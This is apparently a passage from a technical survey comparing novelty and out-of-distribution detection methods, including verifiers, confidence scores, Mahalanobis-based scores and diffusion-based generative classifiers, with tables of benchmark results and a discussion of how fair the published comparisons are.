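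The ablations, in percent, separate the effects of the label and the image summary.

| Guidance | AUROC | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| Predicted view | 75.3 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Image summary | 77.4 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| Both | 77.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |

The predicted view adds 5.7 points of AUROC on its own but only 0.2 once the model has the image summary, perhaps because the summary already indicates the view. Precision gains more, 3.3 points, but it depends on the threshold. These results are much weaker evidence for the value of the label than MoodCat's results are.

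The reported accuracy, precision and F1 score imply that the full system rejects about 20% of heart frames and accepts about 25% of frames showing other anatomy. If the classifier mislabels 12% of the heart frames, the system rejects at least 8% of heart frames despite a correct label. Mishra and colleagues measured only how well the system separated hearts from other anatomy, so it is unclear how many of the classifier's mistakes about the heart view the system would catch.

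### Requests to a dialogue system

A language model can estimate p(x|y) for text by predicting each word from the previous words and a label. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, by Gangal, Arora and colleagues, uses this method to detect requests that a digital assistant can't handle. The labels are the types of request the assistant supports, and a recurrent neural network receives the label along with each word of the sentence.

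The novelty score is p(x), the sum over all the labels, so it can't check the label a classifier chose. Gangal and colleagues also correct the likelihood with a background model, as Ren and colleagues did for bacterial DNA. Gangal and colleagues train this smaller, unlabelled model on sentences with random words replaced.

In earlier tests, researchers typically removed some types of request from training and treated them as unfamiliar. Gangal and colleagues instead asked people to write sentences outside the assistant's abilities, and had two other people check each one. The resulting 4,590 sentences include "fix a pot of coffee" and questions about which colours go well together. Likelihood ratios matched or beat earlier methods on every dataset, and the gains were larger on the new sentences than on the artificial tests. Plain likelihood did not separate familiar from unfamiliar requests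 well. Using labels to train the generative model improved the results further, even though the score sums over all the labels.

Short requests may also suit a verifier that checks the predicted label, because a wrong label could stand out much more clearly in them than in a photograph. The requests average about seven words. If a model gives each word a probability of about one in 20, the log-likelihood of a request is about −21 nats. A lead of 14 nats for the correct label would be two thirds of that total, whereas it was less than 0.2% of the total for a CIFAR-10 image.

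### Curated tests and live use

None of these studies observed a verifier in live use. Researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs in every test collection, and those inputs were often far more common than in practice. Every photograph in the first part of Chan and colleagues' benchmark contains an unexpected object, and 42% of the ultrasound test frames show something other than a heart. Such tests can't establish how often a system would raise a false alarm during an ordinary drive or scan.

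Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for real-world use. The benchmark also uses the true labels to choose the threshold for its object-level results, but Shoeb and colleagues point out that developers rarely have enough labelled unexpected objects to do this in practice. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that high false positive rates still hinder the use of pixel-level detectors in safety-critical systems.

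Speed is now less of an obstacle, at least for density models of features. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots at 75 frames per second, three times their target of 25. They did not test it in a moving vehicle, and the timing excludes loading and preparing the images.

Even reliable detection would not determine how the car should respond. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how detections affect a vehicle's planning, and note that an animal on the road calls for a different response than lost cargo.

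## How verifiers compare with classifier-only confidence scores

A classifier-only score takes almost no computation, so a verifier is worth running only if it catches errors that such a score misses. Li and colleagues tested these scores with 14 ImageNet classifiers on unfamiliar images from ImageNet-OOD, textures, and iNaturalist's plants and animals. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With the maximum softmax probability, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed. The averages were above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score, and entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels.

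Better classifiers accepted fewer unfamiliar images, but still accepted many. With softmax, a ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD, and the very large ViT-G/14 accepted 56.2%. Changing the score had mixed effects. With the maximum logit instead of softmax, the ResNet-50 accepted fewer textures (54.4%, down from 66.2%) but slightly more of ImageNet-OOD (80.4%, up from 77.4%).

### Two kinds of uncertainty

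A classifier's probabilities measure uncertainty about which label applies, but novelty detection depends on whether any label applies. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, x = 0 is an ordinary input, but the classifier's probabilities don't clearly favor any label. The classifier assigns almost all the probability to one label at x = 8, even though that input is very unusual.

Li and colleagues found both situations in ImageNet. Many of its photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is valid and the classifier divides its probability among them. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the scores fell to about 0.6. The opposite failure occurred with photographs of striped textures, which the classifiers labelled as confidently as familiar images. In a smaller experiment, a network that had seen only cars and trucks in training labelled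 dogs as trucks with the same confidence it gave real trucks.

More training data does not close this gap. Some methods, including ensembles, estimate uncertainty about the network's parameters, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not novel inputs exist. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to classify planes, dogs and trucks, and its novelty detection got worse as they added training examples.

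Adding a "something else" class worked only for novel objects that resembled the training examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice.

They also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. At the 95% threshold, the four scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, while a random score would accept 95%. For QNLI, a collection adapted from questions about Wikipedia, their table lists 83% to 88%, but their text gives a figure above 92%.

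The SNLI result is less damaging than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if BART's answer is wrong. A detector that rejected every SNLI pair would discard BART's correct answers along with its wrong ones.

### Where confidence scores do well

For ordinary misclassifications, the right quantity to measure is uncertainty about the label. If the classifier's probabilities are exact, the chance that the chosen label ŷ is wrong is 1 − p(ŷ|x). Rejecting the inputs with the lowest maximum probability then removes the most expected mistakes possible for a given number of rejections, so adding a density can't improve the result. Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities, but the available evidence is consistent with the theory. In tests by Shao and colleagues, calibrated softmax detected mistakes as well as a density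 model of the features for one network and better for the other.

Softmax scores also tend to improve as the classifier improves. Across 54 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found that novelty detection improved almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that, the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models were trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, so those images were not really new to them.

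Li and colleagues criticise these methods but describe softmax as simple, popular and still highly competitive. Current benchmark results support this for photographs but not for more specialised images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 scores on ten tasks. The table gives average AUROC in percent for some of them. GEN uses only the classifier's predicted probabilities, and the last three rows use class-conditional Gaussians fitted to the classifier's features.

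| Score | Natural images | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| Maximum logit | 79.5 | 54.8 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| Energy | 70.1 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| GEN | 85.8 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 83.5 | 95.3 | 86.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 89.1 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 | 93.9 |

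On natural images, softmax slightly beats the plain Mahalanobis distance, and GEN comes within two points of Mahalanobis++. On medical images, the output-based scores are not much better than chance, and on endoscopy video softmax is worse than chance, with an AUROC of 40.0%. One exception to this pattern is a task with images of food-grade products, where energy reached 94.1% and PRISM 90.1%.

PRISM is Krumpl and colleagues' own method. It joins features from early and late layers into one list, finds the 512 directions in which familiar features vary most, and computes two numbers. The first, s_proj, is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions. The second, s_res, is the squared length of whatever lies outside them. The score is

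s(x) = −s_proj(x) · s_res(x)

Fitting it requires only familiar data. Like the original Mahalanobis method, it uses the nearest class rather than the predicted one, so the rankings reflect how well methods detect novelty much more than how well they check predicted labels.

Other recent rankings favour other methods. PLF, from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), works on an already trained classifier. It was the only method in its comparison to finish in the top three on all four standard OpenOOD benchmarks, and it was tuned on OpenOOD's validation outliers. Zhang and colleagues benchmarked nearly 40 methods and found that none was best across all datasets.

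### A table of like-for-like comparisons

A fair comparison uses the same classifier and test images for the verifier and the classifier-only score. The table lists comparisons that come close to this. Figures are AUROC in percent, except in the last row, which gives AUPR. The classifier-only column names one score from each comparison, not always the strongest.

| Verifier | Familiar data, classifier | Use of outliers | Classifier-only | Verifier | Added cost |
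|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoodCat | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | None in training | 83.8 (energy) | 91.4 | About ¾ of a ResNet18 pass in its basic form |
| DiffGuard | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | None in training | 87.4 (energy) | 90.9 | Many diffusion steps |
| DiffGuard, unlabelled diffusion model | ImageNet, ResNet50 | Some settings compared on test outliers | 73.5 (maximum logit) | 76.6 | About 20 seconds |
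| Relative Mahalanobis | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, near novelty | None | 76.0 (softmax) | 77.0 | One distance per class |
| PRISM | Ten tasks, standard networks | None | 72.7 (GEN) | 93.9 | Under 1% of running time |
| Redrawn street scene | Cityscapes, FCN-8, ordinary mistakes | None; trained on labelling mistakes | 50.3 (softmax) | 55.5 | A generator and a comparison network |

The verifiers lead in every row, although a stronger classifier-only score could erase relative Mahalanobis's one-point lead. MoodCat offers the best evidence for using the predicted label, because its performance collapsed when the generator did not receive it. Relative Mahalanobis and PRISM never use the predicted label, yet PRISM has the largest gain and nearly the lowest overhead. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, PRISM added less than 1% to the running time when the system processed at least 16 images at once.

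DiffGuard's advantage depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 it accepted 49.1% of unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold, compared with 48.1% for the energy score. On ImageNet it accepted 79.4%, compared with 72.2% for the maximum logit. At that threshold, DiffGuard was worse at detecting unfamiliar images in both cases, despite its higher AUROC and much longer running time.

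Only the last row measures ordinary mistakes, and there the redrawn scene accounted for only part of the gain.

Some class-conditional models don't beat classifier-only scores. On ImageNet-200, the density from Järve and colleagues' diffusion model of features did far worse than calibrated softmax.

### Why many published comparisons are unfair

The Deep Verifier Network is not in the table because its published comparison is hard to interpret. Che and colleagues state that ODIN ran on a Wide ResNet, a more powerful network than the ResNet34 their verifier checked. But figures they list for ODIN match those Lee and colleagues obtained with an ordinary ResNet. The verifier's figures are also inconsistent.

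Many papers take some of their results from other sources. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) combines numbers from the original papers with numbers from the OpenOOD leaderboard. This saves a lot of computation, but results in the same table may come from differently trained classifiers or differently tuned detectors. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that test conditions vary so much between papers that it remains unclear which methods work.

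The ranking of the Mahalanobis distance and softmax can reverse between two networks with the same name. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives the Mahalanobis distance 55.4% on near novelty and 74.3% on far novelty, well below softmax. *RankOOD* (2025) also ranks softmax higher in an ImageNet comparison. Its figures are unlabelled but appear to be false positive rates, which would mean that the Mahalanobis distance accepts 79.1% of near-novel inputs and softmax 54.8%. However, Krumpl and colleagues report an average of 89.8% for the Mahalanobis distance and 77.9% for softmax.

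Krumpl and colleagues' third group of "extreme" outliers, weighted equally with the other two, cannot explain the reversal. Even with a perfect score on that group, the Mahalanobis average calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures would rise to only 76.6%. The two teams must have used different trained networks or implementations. Different training is a plausible cause, as it was when normalising features helped one ResNet-50 but not another.

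Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, for choosing settings on the test samples. Their benchmark instead provides separate validation outliers whose categories do not appear in the test set. They also admit that in the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers available for training shared categories with the test outliers, which turned novelty detection into ordinary supervised classification.

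Even separate validation outliers may not represent the unfamiliar inputs a system will encounter. Krumpl and colleagues tested a version of the Mahalanobis method that uses outliers to weight each layer. It averaged 98.4% on medical images but only 54.4% on ImageNet-1K. When they varied the validation outliers, the most heavily weighted layers changed, sometimes even between two sets of near-novelty outliers for the same classifier.

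Labels such as "near" also vary between papers. Gao and colleagues follow the first version of OpenOOD and list iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near novelty for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues later put both datasets in the far group, which they defined by how easily existing detectors recognised the images.

### Combining the two kinds of score

Confidence scores and verifiers could work well together if they fail on different inputs. Gao and colleagues applied the classifier-only score first and used DiffGuard only on the images that score left in doubt. The table gives ImageNet averages in percent, with the false positive rate (FPR) measured when 95% of familiar images are accepted. ViM combines the classifier's logits with the part of its features that lies outside the main directions of variation in familiar images' features.

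| Baseline | AUROC alone | AUROC with DiffGuard | FPR alone | FPR with DiffGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 73.5 | 81.4 | 72.2 | 57.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.8 | 82.9 | 71.7 | 63.4 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 59.7 |

All three combinations outperform DiffGuard alone on both measures. They also save time, averaging about four seconds per image instead of 20 if one image in five needs the slower version of DiffGuard. On CIFAR-10, adding energy raised DiffGuard's AUROC only from 90.88% to 90.94%.

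When a confidence score is applied first, the verifier never checks novel inputs that the score confidently accepts. On ImageNet-O, a set of images that classifiers confidently mislabel, the maximum logit alone accepted every image at the 95% threshold, and combining it with the verifier still accepted 87.1%. The confidence filter in SynthCP, Xia and colleagues' road-scene system, has the same problem.

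Adding the scores avoids this rule but gave less consistent results. Li and colleagues summed normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage over the separate scores on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the separate scores either. When a network gives a dog the same features as a cat, its logits will match too, so neither score can distinguish them. DiffGuard compares images outside the classifier on ImageNet, which may be why it complements the classifier's scores better.

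### Counting mistakes and novel inputs together

A user who receives a wrong label may not care whether the input was novel or just difficult. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) observes that four research fields study these errors, each with its own measures and baselines. It argues that tests limited to new classes ignore most of the relevant causes, because classifiers also fail when conditions change but the correct label is still one of the classes they know.

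The formal objective in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is to minimise the "open space risk", the proportion of accepted inputs that are novel when familiar and novel inputs carry equal weight. This objective ignores classification errors among familiar inputs, so a familiar cat that the classifier calls a dog counts as a correct acceptance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the classification task should matter too.

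A joint evaluation can treat correct predictions as the inputs to accept, and both mistakes and novel inputs as the inputs to reject. Its AUROC is a weighted average:

A_joint = w · A_mistakes + (1 − w) · A_novel

Here w is the share of failures that are mistakes on familiar inputs. A_mistakes and A_novel measure how well the score separates correct predictions from each kind of failure.

Which method is better can depend on the share of failures that are ordinary mistakes. Suppose a confidence score has an A_mistakes of 0.85 and an A_novel of 0.75, while a verifier has 0.70 and 0.90. The verifier is better if that share is below half, and the confidence score is better if it is above half.

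When a classifier is weak, most of its failures can be ordinary mistakes on familiar images. The ImageNet classifier in the DiffGuard tests was 76.1% accurate, so it would make 2,390 mistakes on 10,000 familiar images. Adding 500 novel images would make w 0.83. The confidence score in the example would then reach 0.83 and the verifier 0.73. A detector that caught every novel image but none of the mistakes would miss 83% of the failures. With a 95% accurate classifier, the same images would produce 500 mistakes alongside the 500 novel images, and the two methods would score the same.

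These values are hypothetical because verifier papers seldom report A_mistakes. The risk plots of Wang and colleagues, which count both kinds of failure, are an exception. The success of their hybrid system supports dividing the work between generators and an ordinary network, but the system succeeded on handwritten characters, where generative models perform unusually well.

### Replacing the classifier with a generative one

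A developer could let the class-conditional model choose the label instead of adding a verifier. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, using diffusion models for images and autoregressive models for text.

1. Add random noise ε to the image x to obtain x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t sets how much of the image remains.
2. Ask the model to predict the noise, once for each label y.
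3. Repeat with many noise samples and average the squared errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The error stands in for the log density, up to constants:

log p(x|y) ≈ −E[‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²]

A lower error means a higher likelihood. For text, the model receives a label marker before the first word and computes the probability of the whole passage in one pass per label.

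Li, Kumar and Pathak wanted to avoid shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but have no necessary connection to it. In CelebA, for example, few blond people are men, so a classifier can use gender to help predict hair colour. The table gives accuracy in percent under changed conditions. "Worst group" means the group with the lowest accuracy, such as blond men. The middle column shows the best of four conventional classifiers, three of which were designed to resist shortcuts.

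| Dataset | Test | Standard classifier | Best conventional | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | New hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Worst region, later period | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments, online comments | Worst group | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

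The generative classifier led on all five datasets, though by only half a point on CelebA. It also had the best accuracy on familiar test data for three of them, but on CivilComments it reached only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the standard classifier.

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the gains to the training objective. Once an ordinary classifier fits most examples using a shortcut, it learns little more from them. A generative model must model the whole input, so it keeps learning from those examples. To test this explanation on CivilComments, they trained the same architecture with several objectives. Adding a p(x) objective to ordinary classification left worst-group accuracy at about 35%, while training the model on p(x|y) raised it to 61.4%.

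In a Gaussian simulation, the generative classifier's advantage depended on how reliable the useful feature was. The classifier largely ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples when that feature was reliable, but it became less accurate than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data when the feature was noisier.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Li, Kumar and Pathak call impractically high for current diffusion classifiers. They used 100 noise samples per label, so a two-label task required 200 network evaluations per image. At that rate, 1,000 labels would require 100,000 evaluations. A verifier based on the same model would need only the 100 evaluations for the predicted label.

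### Accuracy under changed conditions is not novelty detection

A generative classifier needs only the correct label to have a higher density than the other labels. The density itself can be far too high or too low. Li, Kumar and Pathak illustrate this by mixing each class's density with an arbitrary distribution that is the same for every class:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

If all labels are equally likely and λ is above zero, the second term never changes which label has the highest density, so the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one, however badly it describes the inputs.

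This construction can make a verifier fail. In the one-dimensional example, with classes centred at −2 and 2, let p_other be N(8, 1) and λ = 1/2. The classifier still switches from A to B at x = 0, but the density under B is now about 0.2 at both x = 2 and x = 8. A verifier that rejected x = 8 with the original densities would now accept it as readily as the centre of class B.

The two goals can also conflict. The slides from the new hospital in Camelyon17 look different, but the existing labels still apply, and the generative classifier classifies 90.8% of the slides correctly. A detector that rejected them all as unfamiliar would discard mostly correct answers. Training for detection can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers, it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on familiar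 classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%.

Li, Kumar and Pathak report no tests on new classes. A developer could try rejecting images whose error is high even under the best label, but this is risky. Denoising loss is the same kind of quantity that ranks labels here, and in the ImageNet diffusion model that Li and colleagues tested, it failed badly at separating textures from familiar photographs.
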